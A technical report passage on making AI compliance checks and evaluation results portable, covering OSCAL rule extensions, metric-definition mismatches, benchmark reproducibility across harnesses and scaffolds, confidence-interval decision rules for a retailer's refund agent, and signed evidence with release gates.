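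The class-imbalance check does not match its description. According to the walkthrough, it requires the smaller class to make up at least 20% of the dataset. The smaller class makes up 30%, but the software reports 0.429 because it divides the size of the smaller class (300) by that of the larger (700). A smaller class of 17% would therefore pass, with a ratio of about 0.205.

### The same name in other tools

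The formula for disparate impact also varies outside this software. Fiddler, a monitoring company, divides the lower group rate by the higher one, so the result never exceeds 1. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* divides one named group's rate by the other's, so the result can exceed 1 and swapping the groups changes it. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives disparate impact as another name for demographic parity, the condition that a model's predictions don't depend on the group.

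The acceptable range also differs. Holistic AI's *Binary Classification* accepts values from 0.8 to 1.2, treating a high ratio as unfair to the other group. A lesson in Venturalitica's *Writing Code-First Policy (The Engineer)* describes a check as requiring a ratio from 0.8 to 1.25, but the rule itself only tests whether the value is above 0.80. The missing upper limit is harmless with Fiddler's formula, but with AWS's formula a ratio of 1.5 would pass despite being outside the described range.

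A shared layer could fix this by making `metric_key` point to a published, versioned definition instead of a bare name. The definition would state the formula, the groups, the favourable outcome and the columns. It could also include a test dataset with the correct result, so that users could check whether two tools give the same answer before using either on a real system. The dataset could be small, since four rows of counts were enough to expose the problem in the credit test.

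### Rules as programs and as constraints on a graph

OSCAL stores a rule as data, and other software applies it. Several designs from 2026 put more of the rule in the file itself. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) describes four of them.

Audit-as-Code and Governance-as-Code both turn requirements into executable policy. Audit-as-Code links governance requirements to versioned policies and to programs that check bundles of evidence, with stricter release decisions for riskier systems. Governance-as-Code breaks the EU AI Act's obligations into 43 acceptance criteria, written in Rego, a language for policy rules, and tries them on two enterprise deployments. For the retailer, a Rego rule could read the test results, divide unauthorised cases by all cases and block the release if the result exceeds 0.01. Because the arithmetic is in the rule, two organisations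 that run it on the same input get the same answer, but they still have to agree on what the input means. If the engineer's script labels late refunds as authorised, the rule will calculate the rate from the wrong count.

Ontological Knowledge Blocks stores evidence as a graph, in which facts are points joined by named links, and compiles regulatory duties into constraints on that graph in a language called SHACL. Its developers tested it on an AI-assisted system that allocates computing resources. Such constraints are well suited to finding missing links. They can require every release to have a test result, every result to name a system version, and every version to have a risk owner. The retailer's first failure, a register entry with no version attached, would violate a constraint of this kind. SHACL's core language can also compare a stored value with a limit, but it doesn't do arithmetic,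 so another program would have to compute the 3% first. The fourth design, SACO, also uses a structured representation and records gaps in the information explicitly, where many formats leave a field blank.

These designs could work together. A graph constraint can check that the evidence is complete, a Rego rule can produce the decision, and an OSCAL file can report the result to an auditor who uses neither. But the retailer would then have the same limit in several places, and would have to generate every copy from one original to keep them consistent.

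### Whether to extend OSCAL

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give three reasons for building on OSCAL. First, it already has validators, converters and users. Second, NIST maintains both OSCAL and the AI risk framework, so an official AI profile would be a natural next step. Third, one OSCAL file can refer to the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together, so an organisation would not have to document the same check three times. They also cite savings of 40–70% in compliance costs, but that figure is for regulatory technology in general, so it isn't evidence for OSCAL in AI.

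The first reason is the strongest, but it is more limited than it seems. Existing tools ignore the new properties, as they do custom properties in CycloneDX. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues count this as an advantage because old tools keep working. But an old tool would open the retailer's file, display the description and ignore the 1% limit.

The software's documentation is also inconsistent about the format. The sample policy in the paper puts its checks inside an assessment plan, in a block that NIST's schema provides for component definitions. The researchers report schema validation for the results files that the software writes, but not for the policy files it reads. The policy on Venturalitica's package page has yet another structure. Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide* explains only three of the 16 properties and adds others for choosing columns and groups. The guide allows both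 ">" and "gt" for the same comparison, so another vendor's tool would have to handle both.

According to the guide, the software silently skips a check by default if the check's inputs are missing. If a policy has five checks and one is skipped, an auditor may see four passes and no failures, and would need the original list of checks to notice the omission. A results file should therefore name every required check, including those that did not run.

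The evidence for the extension is also limited to the credit model and the medical-imaging system. The researchers left language models and live monitoring for later, so nobody has yet shown the extension working on anything like the refund agent. Cilla Ugarte's company maintains the software, but others can inspect the code.

OSCAL looks like a reasonable format for checks and results, particularly for organisations that already use it for security. Its AI extension is not yet enough for two vendors to exchange a check and compute the same answer. They would need shared metric definitions and a rule that a tool must report any property it can't apply, whichever format they used.

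### The EU timetable

Much of the demand for machine-readable checks comes from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document risks, tests and logs. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wrote before the postponement and give the date as August 2026.

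A wrong category can therefore give a wrong deadline. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues classify their medical-imaging system under point 5(a) of the Act's list of high-risk uses, which concerns access to public benefits. The Act covers medical devices through product-safety law, so the later deadline applies. A compliance tool that used the paper's category would set the deadline eight months too early.

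Providers are also waiting for harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the duties it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). In April 2026 the first one, prEN 18286 on quality management, was still a draft in public enquiry, and the EU had not cited it. Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but this certification concerns how they manage AI and doesn't supply technical evidence about a particular system.

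Anyone writing checks today therefore has to cite the Act's articles directly and add the standards later. Adding them is easier if each check links to a requirement by identifier instead of containing a pasted copy of the text. The retailer's agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, since paying refunds is not among the listed uses, and the retailer's reason for writing a proper check is the money it lost.

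### The 1% limit as a check

The retailer can write its limit with the 16 properties, but it needs a few more fields to make the check unambiguous. The table marks these as added.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `policy_id`, `objective_id`, `risk_id`, `treatment_id` | Links to the four entries in the retailer's own register |
| `target_type` | System |
| System version (added) | The identifier computed from the agent's list of parts |
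| `metric_key` | unauthorised-refund-share, version 1 |
| Definition (added) | Test cases with at least one refund that the policy forbids, divided by all test cases |
| Policy text (added) | Digest of the refund policy in force |
| `operator`, `threshold` | At most 0.01 |
| Decision rule (added) | Pass only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is at most 1% |
| `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_window` | Validation, once per test run |
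| `evaluation_method` | Hybrid: a script decides clear cases and staff decide the rest |
| `severity`, `enforcement_mode` | High, block |
| `risk_acceptance_criteria` | The finance director accepts the remaining risk if the check passes |
| `threshold_justification` | Refund staff, given the same cases, made unauthorised refunds in about 1% |
| `stakeholder_consultation_ref` | Minutes of the meeting between finance and customer service |
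| Worked examples (added) | Short cases with the correct verdict for each |

The definition has to specify the denominator of the percentage. Suppose the agent paid a refund in 300 of the 500 cases, and 15 of those refunds were unauthorised. The "unauthorised refund rate" could then be 3% of cases or 5% of refunds.

The decision rule matters just as much. If the check compares the observed share with 1%, the agent can fail up to five of 500 cases and still pass. The stricter rule in the table allows only one failure, because it requires the test to give good grounds to believe that the true rate is within the limit. The engineer's 4 in 500 would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Both rules are defensible, but the retailer has to choose one before it sees the score, and `operator` and `threshold` alone cannot record which one it chose.

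If the reason for a threshold is written down, people can tell when the threshold needs review. The 1% in this example is based on how staff handled the same cases. If the engineer replaces the test set with harder conversations, the staff figure no longer applies, and somebody should measure staff on the new cases or find another basis for the limit.

For the same reason, the retailer should not reuse the check in production. The extension lets an author tag one check for both validation and monitoring, with a single threshold, but the retailer's 1% applies only to its deliberately awkward test cases. Monitoring needs a second check with its own threshold, linked to the same risk.

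The worked examples are the easiest addition. One might describe a customer who asks for a small refund six weeks after the return period ended, and give "unauthorised" as the correct verdict if the agent pays. The engineer's original script checked only amounts, so it would have labelled the payment "authorised", and she would have found the error before running the other 500 cases.

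## Running tests and exchanging their results

The refund check now has a definition, a threshold and a decision rule, but two tools can still apply it to the same version of the agent and get different scores. The score depends partly on how someone runs the test, and result files often omit those details.

### Same model, same questions, different scores

In a well-known case from 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when tested with the HELM harness, and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness. Anyone who saw only the scores could have thought they came from two different models. Batzner and colleagues use this case to show why a score should be reported with the harness that produced it. Harnesses can mark a multiple-choice question in several ways. One may check an answer the model writes, while another takes the option to which the model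 gives the highest probability. They may also put different instructions or worked examples before the question.

An agent's score depends on even more. It includes a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by passing messages, running tool calls and deciding when to retry or stop. For the refund test, the possible effects include these:

| What varies between runs | How it could change the refund score |
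|---|---|
| Prompts | A simulated customer who threatens a bad review may get more exceptions than a polite one |
| Scoring code | A script that checks only amounts misses late refunds |
| Serving software | A server that cuts replies short may lose a refund call at the end of a reply |
| Sampling settings | At a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random, a rare mistake may appear in one run and not the next |
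| Scaffold | Software that repeats a failed refund call may pay twice |
| Tools | An agent that can look up purchase dates should make fewer late refunds than one that relies on the customer's word |
| Budget | A limit of five steps may end the conversation before the customer has pressed hard |

Two programs can also report different numbers for identical model behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The program adds up the model's loss over the whole text, divides it by a count, and takes the exponential. Some programs divide by the number of tokens, the pieces into which the model splits text, and others by the number of words:

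- perplexity per token = exp(total loss / tokens)
- perplexity per word = exp(total loss / words)

Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on a set of Wikipedia articles. They attribute the whole difference to whether the loss is divided by the number of tokens or the number of words. The natural logarithms of the two values are 1.699 and 2.174. If the total loss is the same, their ratio is the number of tokens per word, about 1.28. Researchers often use perplexity to measure how much compression has damaged a model. Someone who compared the original's per-token 5.47 with a compressed copy's per-word 8.79 would conclude that compression had done serious damage, when it might have done none.

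The same calculation for another model in their comparison, OPT-6.7B, gives only 1.05 tokens per word (from 10.86 and 12.29), which looks too low for software that splits uncommon words into pieces. The two programs may also have computed slightly different losses, for instance by cutting the articles into segments of different lengths. No conversion factor would then be exact.

### A rerun of fourteen benchmarks

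Batzner and colleagues also tested whether they could reproduce published results. They took HELM's records for three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks, ran the same recipes on their own machines, and compared the scores case by case. They matched cases by hashing each prompt together with its correct answer, which worked for 39 of the 42 model-benchmark combinations.

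| Benchmark | What differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching, all three models | The two runs had no cases in common | A newer version of a data library ordered the rows differently |
| SyntheticReasoning-Natural, Pythia | The published answers were empty and scored zero | The replies began with a line break, which the recipe treats as a signal to stop |
| WikiFact, all three models | About 8% of scores disagreed | Probably random sampling |
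| Several others, mostly Pythia | Smaller disagreements | Unknown |

In Entity-Matching, the task is to decide whether two product listings describe the same item. The recipe draws 1,000 pairs using a fixed random seed, but the two runs drew different sets of pairs. The seed picks positions in a table, and pandas, the library that builds the table, had changed the order of the rows. The researchers confirmed this cause by running the recipe with the old and new versions of the software. Both runs numbered their cases in the same way, so matching by number would have shown complete overlap while comparing answers to different questions.

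Pythia produced text, but HELM trimmed each reply to nothing because it began with a line break. The resulting zeros look like the scores of a weak model. The older version of HELM had sent the requests to a hosting company, while the rerun used a local library and got replies that were not empty. The researchers could see the problem in the stored answers, but they had to check HELM's own files and source code to find out which service had produced them.

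WikiFact is different because its recipe samples answers at random, so some disagreement between runs is normal. If a run gets a case right with probability p, two independent runs agree on that case with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 92% when p is 4%. The three models agreed with their published scores on 92.0% to 92.7% of the score pairs, so random sampling alone could explain the disagreement. Other changes can't be ruled out, particularly as the published files kept one answer per case and the rerun kept five.

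The researchers could not tell whether the copy of the weights, the numerical precision, the tokenizer or the serving software caused the remaining differences.

The retailer can copy the method by storing a digest of every test case and the agent's full output. For an agent, the digest has to cover the frozen copy of the order database and the date given to the agent, as well as the text of the case. Otherwise, "I want to return order 1182" would have the same digest in March and in June, even though the return period may have ended in between.

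### Scaffolds, tools and budgets

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, measured how much the scaffold affects benchmark scores. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with its maker's own scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) and with a common one, Terminus-2. After adjusting statistically for benchmark difficulty, they found that the estimated effects spanned 45 percentage points across models and 9 across scaffolds, so the choice of model mattered about five times as much as the choice of scaffold.

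These are averages over many benchmarks, and each maker's scaffold ran only with that maker's models. Results on a single benchmark can look very different. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Batzner and colleagues list two Claude models under two scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

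Changing the scaffold reverses the ranking of the two models. A tool therefore can't correct for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and a result that names only the model is close to useless for predicting how an agent will do. The scaffold also affects cost. On another benchmark, CocoaBench, the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds both reached 45.1% with GPT-5.4, but Codex cost an average of $0.70 per task and OpenClaw cost $1.00.

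Time limits also affect scores. Shi and colleagues selected 82 hard tasks and ran nine models on them under two scaffolds each, for 1,476 attempts in all. Of these, 453 ended in a timeout with no answer. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks with Codex and 19.5% with Terminus-2, which has no built-in image or web tools. It attempted each task only once per scaffold, so some of this seven-task difference may be luck.

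Whoever runs a test has to decide how to count attempts that never finish. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, separates errors, where the harness breaks before the agent can start, from failures, where the agent tries and gets it wrong. It counts a timeout as a failure. This is sensible in a test of ability, but the refund test checks whether the agent does something it should not do. An agent that runs out of time issues no refund, so a script that checks only for forbidden refunds will count the case as a success. A provider outage halfway through the test would then improve the score. The retailer needs separate counts of completed cases, timeouts and harness errors, and a limit on how many cases may go unfinished before the run is void.

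Some settings are hard to record because the agent software doesn't expose them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran Claude Code on a different company's model with the temperature and other sampling settings fixed. Claude Code's command line doesn't offer all of these settings, so a small program between the agent and the model inserted the values into every request. A record built from the agent's configuration file alone would have missed those values, so the test harness should take them from the requests that reached the model.

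### Making agent tests portable

Agent benchmarks usually come with their own environment, rules of interaction and scoring code. Without a common format, each pair of agent and benchmark needs its own connection. Harbor, a Python library that grew out of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, defines a common task format, so each agent and each benchmark needs only one connection. As of May 2026, it supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Linking 22 agents to 80 benchmarks this way takes 102 connections instead of 1,760.

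A Harbor task has four parts, which would look like this for one refund case:

| Part | Refund case |
|---|---|
| Instruction | What the agent has to do, and the customer's message |
| Environment | A container with the frozen order database, the refund policy and a test copy of the refund tool |
| Tests | A script that compares the refunds made with the policy |
| Solution | A sequence of actions that settles the case correctly |

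*COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026), a benchmark built on Harbor, describes how a trial runs. Harbor starts a fresh sandbox, lets the agent work in it, runs the tests, and writes the score and logs to files. Others can then inspect the task, settings and output.

Moving a benchmark to a new format can change its scores. Shi and colleagues report that small differences in prompts, default settings, base software or scoring scripts can shift a result by several points. They therefore check that every reference solution passes on each converted benchmark. They also run the same agent on the original and converted versions, normally three times each, to see whether the average scores agree within their margins of error.

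Running the reference solutions exposed many faults in the original benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, 15 tasks were invalid and the tests for 9 more timed out. The grader also rejected reference patches that did not end with a line break. The scoring script for DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, needed eleven corrections before the benchmark's reference answers received full marks.

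This check catches scoring code that is too strict but misses code that is too lenient, such as the engineer's original refund script, which would have passed every correct solution. To catch lenient code, the retailer can reuse the worked examples from its check, giving the tests wrong solutions too and requiring them to reject each one.

The comparison of averages also has a weakness, because it relies on finding evidence of a difference, and three runs of a noisy benchmark provide little. A noisier benchmark has a wider margin of error, which makes the comparison easier to pass. For CyberGym, a security benchmark, the comparison covered only 10 of 1,507 tasks.

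GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated apps, shows how both checks can miss a fault. All 800 reference solutions passed, and the researchers compared 100 tasks using the benchmark's own agent. Human reviewers selecting hard tasks later received four from GAIA2. In all four, the converted version never triggered the simulated events that the scoring code was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. This was probably because the checks used a mode built for the benchmark's own agent, while the later runs used command-line agents. Reviewers rejected as broken about a third of the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks.

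Other projects standardise different parts of the process. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) connects each benchmark environment to a single host through the Model Context Protocol, a common way for models to call tools. The agent sees the tools of every benchmark at once and has to pick the relevant ones. This is more realistic but harder than the original benchmarks, so the scores are not interchangeable. Batzner and colleagues group Exgentic with Harbor as efforts to standardise how agent tests run. Exgentic publishes a leaderboard that covers several existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench and AppWorld, and its published data include scores, session counts and costs.

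*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) presents a format that describes a test instead of packaging its code. A problem file provides some parts of the test, such as the input data, and leaves placeholders for others, such as the model and its output. It also lists the metrics to report. A separate solution file points to the problem file and fills in the placeholders. Software can then check whether the solution supplies everything the problem file requires.

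They tested the format on five benchmark papers. An AI agent wrote the descriptions from the papers and captured 97.4% of the fields on average. A coding agent then had to rebuild each test for one model, with at most three hints from a person. Experts judged that it implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly from the descriptions, compared with 90% from the papers. The entire difference came from a single benchmark of brain scans, so it is weak evidence that the format works better than a paper. On that benchmark, the agent sometimes replaced complicated scoring rules with simpler ones.

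Benjelloun and colleagues want independent implementations because a scientific claim is more convincing if its results can be reproduced with different code. In a release check, however, an independent implementation is a liability, as the engineer's first scoring script showed. The check should use the same scoring code every time, identified by its digest, and include a description for anyone who wants to review the code.

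### The Every Eval Ever record

Harbor and similar projects make it easier to run tests in the same way, but the results still have to reach the risk register and the release gate. The *Every Eval Ever* record, which Batzner and colleagues divide into five blocks, can carry them there.

| Block | Contents | Refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the result comes from a run or a published document | The retailer, from its own run |
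| Model | Identifier, and the online service or local software that ran it | Dated model name, provider's service |
| Configuration | Temperature, length limits, prompt template, tools, sandbox | As sent to the model |
| Results | Metric, direction, type, range, score, uncertainty | Unauthorised-refund share, lower is better, 0 to 1, with the score |
| Individual cases (optional) | Prompts, messages, tool calls and scores, in a separate file | One line per conversation |

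The source block also states whether the tester is the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor of the record. These categories suit a benchmark of models better than a test of an agent. An auditor would want to know that the retailer built the agent, even though it has no connection with the model's developer.

Few organisations will retype old results, so the project provides converters for three widely used harnesses: HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. The converters do more than rename fields. The HELM converter has to combine several files for each run. The lm-eval-harness converter has to reverse a value, because the harness records whether a higher score is better and the new format records whether a lower score is better. It also has to guess some facts about the model from a line of settings.

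A converter also has to handle missing values. If HELM's file of summary statistics is absent, the converted record may contain no overall score, and a reader will notice. If lm-eval-harness recorded no numerical score for a case, the converter writes a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect. That is cautious for an exam, but in the refund test, where lower is better, a 0 would mean that the agent behaved perfectly. A release gate that averaged these scores would treat missing data as good behaviour. It would be safer to leave the value empty and record why it is missing.

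The schema has few compulsory fields because a stricter one would have excluded most existing results, whose publishers never recorded the settings. Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records and make the gaps visible, which is reasonable for a public collection that would otherwise have no data. A release gate needs a stricter profile of the same format, in which the system identifier, scoring code and number of cases are compulsory. The retailer can apply this profile to its own tests without requiring other users to adopt it.

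Conflicting results can coexist because every run gets its own random identifier. Both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores are valid records, each with the name of its harness. The designers decided not to treat two runs as the same whenever a fixed list of settings matched, because an unrecorded setting may cause their results to differ. Nobody may edit an accepted record. A correction is a new record that links to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a note giving the reason, so analyses that used the old value remain traceable. The drawback is that each user has to work out which records are duplicates and which run to rely on.

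### How complete the records are

In early May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. The model count is too high because the project leaves users to match different names for the same model. For example, its list of the most-tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each.

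The table shows how often selected fields contain a value. Batzner and colleagues calculated this rate for each of the 31 reporting formats and averaged the rates, so a small format counts as much as a large one.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
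| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

The service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in more than 98% of individual results, because the largest sources rarely report it. This is worse than the 27% figure, which describes a typical format rather than what a user will find on opening a random record. For HELM's empty Pythia answers, the researchers had to find the name of the service in old source code.

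### An audit of published results

*Evaluation Cards* audited a collection that draws on the same data. In June 2026, the collection contained 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The audit's main percentages have very different denominators.

| Finding | Out of |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one setting needed for a rerun | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
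| 98.2% have only one reporting party | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| 7.2% have scores that differ by more than the 5% threshold | The other 1.8% of pairs, roughly 900 |
| 51.9% have scores that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

For most benchmarks, the 96.5% depends on only two settings, temperature and maximum output length. Agent benchmarks also need a plan of the evaluation and its limits, and no agent result had both. A record can pass the audit and still omit the random seed and the hardware. But a missing field doesn't always prevent a rerun, because the tester may have used the harness's default, which anyone who knows the harness version can look up.

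Some settings may also have been lost when results were added to the collection. Much of the data comes from leaderboards, which often show little more than a score even when full logs exist. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both model developers and outside testers had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outside testers' records contained 16.6% on average. Developers may disclose less, or their results may more often enter the collection as numbers copied from an announcement.

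The 51.9% is the easiest figure to misuse because it amounts to 94 groups of scores, out of about 50,000 combinations in the collection, and doesn't cover results that only one organisation reported. The gap between 7.2% and 51.9% probably arises because two organisations can report the same benchmark using different metrics, which leaves no scores to compare. Popular benchmarks are also more likely to have scores from several organisations, and an organisation may publish its own score because it differs from an earlier one.

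The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark, whatever its sample size. On a small benchmark, two careful runs can differ by that much by chance alone. Chance cannot explain some larger differences, such as the range of published GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 84.7% to 98.9%. Other differences may come from the records themselves. The audit cites scores for Llama 3.2 on the exam MMLU-Pro of 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another, without giving the model's size. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different models.

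The collection also over-represents English-language benchmarks and very large models. It offers little guidance on how well companies document private tests of their own agents, which nobody has counted. The 98.2% figure seems the most likely to hold elsewhere, because repeating somebody else's test costs money and rarely brings any reward, and the retailer's refund test will also have only one reporter.

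### Six failures in 1,000 cases

Suppose the engineer removes the sentence that caused the bad refunds, corrects her scoring script and doubles the test to 1,000 cases. The agent then makes an unauthorised refund in 6 of them, or 0.6%, which is below the 1% limit.

If the release gate reads only the observed share, the new version passes. But another 1,000 cases of the same kind would probably not produce exactly 6 failures, and the agent's true rate could be higher or lower. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a rare event, the Wilson interval is a better choice than the simplest textbook formula, which can extend below zero. With p as the observed share, n as the number of cases and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

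(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 in 1,000, this gives an interval of about 0.28% to 1.30%. A gate that compares the upper end with the threshold fails the version that the other gate passed. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the score, the threshold and the interval in the result file may be identical.

"Use the upper end of a 95% interval" is still ambiguous. A two-sided interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided interval puts the full 5% at the upper end and uses a z of 1.645, so its upper limit is lower. The retailer's check specifies the one-sided version. The choice changes the check's outcome with 4 failures but not with 6.

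| Rule: at most 1% for... | 6 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0.60%, pass | 0.40%, pass |
| Upper end, one-sided 95% interval | 1.16%, fail | 0.89%, pass |
| Upper end, two-sided 95% interval | 1.30%, fail | 1.02%, fail |

The record therefore has to include the decision rule or a link to the exact version of the check that contains it. Batzner and colleagues provide fields for the score and its uncertainty, but none for an acceptance rule. The retailer would have to put the link in the free-form field for additional details, and another company's gate may ignore that field.

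An agent that fails at 0.6% may still be within its limit, but 1,000 cases are too few to show that with the confidence the retailer asked for. At the same observed share, about 1,700 cases would be enough to pass under the one-sided rule. The engineer should set the number of cases before she starts, because adding cases until the agent passes makes a false pass more likely.

Rerunning the test also makes a pass more likely. An agent with a true failure rate of 1.2% has about a 35% chance of showing no more than 10 failures in 1,000, which is a pass if the gate uses the observed failure rate. If the team can run the test three times and submit the best result, the chance rises above 70%. Keeping every run, as the public collection does, lets a reviewer see the failed runs as well as the pass. The decision rule should also specify which run counts.

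All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. If the engineer wrote 200 conversations and ran each five times, the 6 failures might come from only two conversations, and the true uncertainty would be greater than the formula gives. Readers can check this in the file of individual cases if each line includes an identifier for its conversation.

The simplest protection is to store the two counts, 6 failures and 1,000 cases, beside the percentage. Any tool can then apply the rule its owner has chosen. On its own, 0.6% could also mean 60 failures in 10,000 cases, which would pass all three rules.

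## Deciding when earlier evidence still counts

Repeating the refund test means running a thousand conversations against the hosted model and having staff judge every case that the scoring script can't settle. If the retailer reran every check after every change, correcting a typo in one of the refund tool's error messages would require as much testing as switching to a new model. Teams therefore keep earlier results and rerun only the checks that a change could affect.

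If every new identifier computed from the agent's list of parts required fresh results, the retailer would have to rerun every check whenever a part changed. To reuse a result, the retailer has to declare which parts each check depends on.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied when it is safe to reuse an earlier check's result and describe two ways reuse fails. The check may depend on something missing from its declaration, so the stored result can be out of date without anyone noticing. The result may also be mislabelled: it came from an older version or another deployment, someone edited it, or the team whose work was being tested signed it off.

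### Six conditions for a valid record

In this scheme, a test program digitally signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. The organisation's policy gives each check a contract, which lists the check's dependencies, the maximum age of a result and the keys that may be used to sign it. A stored record is valid for a proposed release if it meets six conditions.

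| Condition | Refund check |
|---|---|
| The signature verifies under a key authorised for this check | The test team's key, not the support manager's |
| The contract is the same as in the current policy | Same dependencies, maximum age and signers |
| The deployment context is the same | Web chat, retail customers, no staff approval |
| Every declared dependency has the same digest | Same refund tool, refund policy and settings |
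| The record is within its maximum age | For example, 90 days |
| The check passed | At most 1%, under the retailer's decision rule |

Each record refers to its own check's contract, so the retailer can shorten the maximum age for a privacy check without invalidating its refund results. The release must still name the current policy and have a valid record for every mandatory check. Riskier systems have more mandatory checks, which gives teams a reason to understate the risk. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's prototype therefore treats the risk classification as a check with its own signed record.

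The contract, as defined, doesn't include the threshold or the decision rule, so if the retailer tightened its limit from 1% to 0.5%, a pass under the old limit would still meet all six conditions. The retailer can prevent this by declaring the check's definition and scoring code as dependencies, like any other file.

### When partial retesting matches full retesting

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that rerunning only some checks leads to the same release decision as rerunning all of them if four things are true:

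1. Each mandatory check's declaration includes everything that can change its outcome.
2. Every declared dependency has a digest, or the policy states some other way to compare versions.
3. Each check always gives the same outcome for the same inputs, or both approaches apply the same statistical decision rule.
4. The gate requires a valid record for every mandatory check under the current policy.

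Checks without a valid record run under both approaches. For the others, matching digests show that the declared inputs haven't changed, and by the first condition no other input affects the outcome. The same inputs give the same outcome, so the gate receives the same passes and failures either way.

Software can enforce the second and fourth conditions. The first is harder to enforce because the record does not show when a dependency is missing, and the third is doubtful for anything built on a language model.

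### Why the gate should ignore the planner

In this design, one program, the planner, compares the new version with the old one and selects which checks to rerun. A second program, the release gate, then determines whether the new version can be released. Many software teams merge these jobs by releasing whenever every scheduled test has passed, so a necessary test that the planner left out can't block the release.

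Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate derives the mandatory checks from the policy and examines each record itself, without reading the planner's output. A faulty planner can therefore waste money on extra tests or delay a release, but it can't get a version through the gate without valid records. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared this gate with two simpler designs on nine manipulations or faults that a gate should stop.

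| Manipulation or fault | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks signatures only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skips a check after its dataset changed | Released | Released | Held |
| Evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone changes a failure to a pass after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| Model team signs its own result | Released | Released | Held |
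| Evidence has expired | Held | Released | Held |
| Policy changed before release | Released | Held | Held |
| High-risk system submitted as low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
| A mandatory check never ran | Released | Held | Held |
| A dependency changed that nobody had declared | Released | Released | Released |
| **Held** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

The signature-only gate confirmed that somebody had signed each record it passed, but didn't check whether that person was allowed to sign it or which version the signature was for. The extra checks in the full gate took almost no time. With nine mandatory checks, the full gate nearly always finished in less than half a millisecond.

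Mukhopadhyay and Nalla wrote the scenarios themselves and assumed that the signing keys are safe and that authorised testers report what they measured, so the result of eight out of nine does not estimate how many real attacks the gate would stop.

### What a signature shows

Companies need a common format for signed evidence so that one company's gate can read another's records. Software security already has three widely used building blocks for this.

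in-toto is a framework for signed claims about how software was made. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains its original scheme. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps in the process, who may perform each one, and what each may take from the step before. Every step then produces a signed record of the digests of its inputs and outputs, and a verifier checks that these records join into an unbroken chain. Nesbitt's example is the backdoor in xz, a compression tool, which an attacker added to the release archive but never to the public source code. A layout that required the archive to match the source would have exposed it. The retailer's version of that rule would require the prompt in the release to be the prompt in the test, and the support manager's second edit would have broken it.

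in-toto's newer format is a statement with a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject is one or more files, the predicate is the claim about them, and the predicate type tells software how to read the claim. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest putting the digests of the tested parts in the subject and the score, decision rule, contract and context in the predicate. This needs some care, because under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches each subject by its digest alone. If the retailer listed ten parts as ten subjects, someone who looked up only the refund tool would find a passing refund test, even if that test had used a different prompt. A single digest of the complete list of dependencies would be a safer subject.

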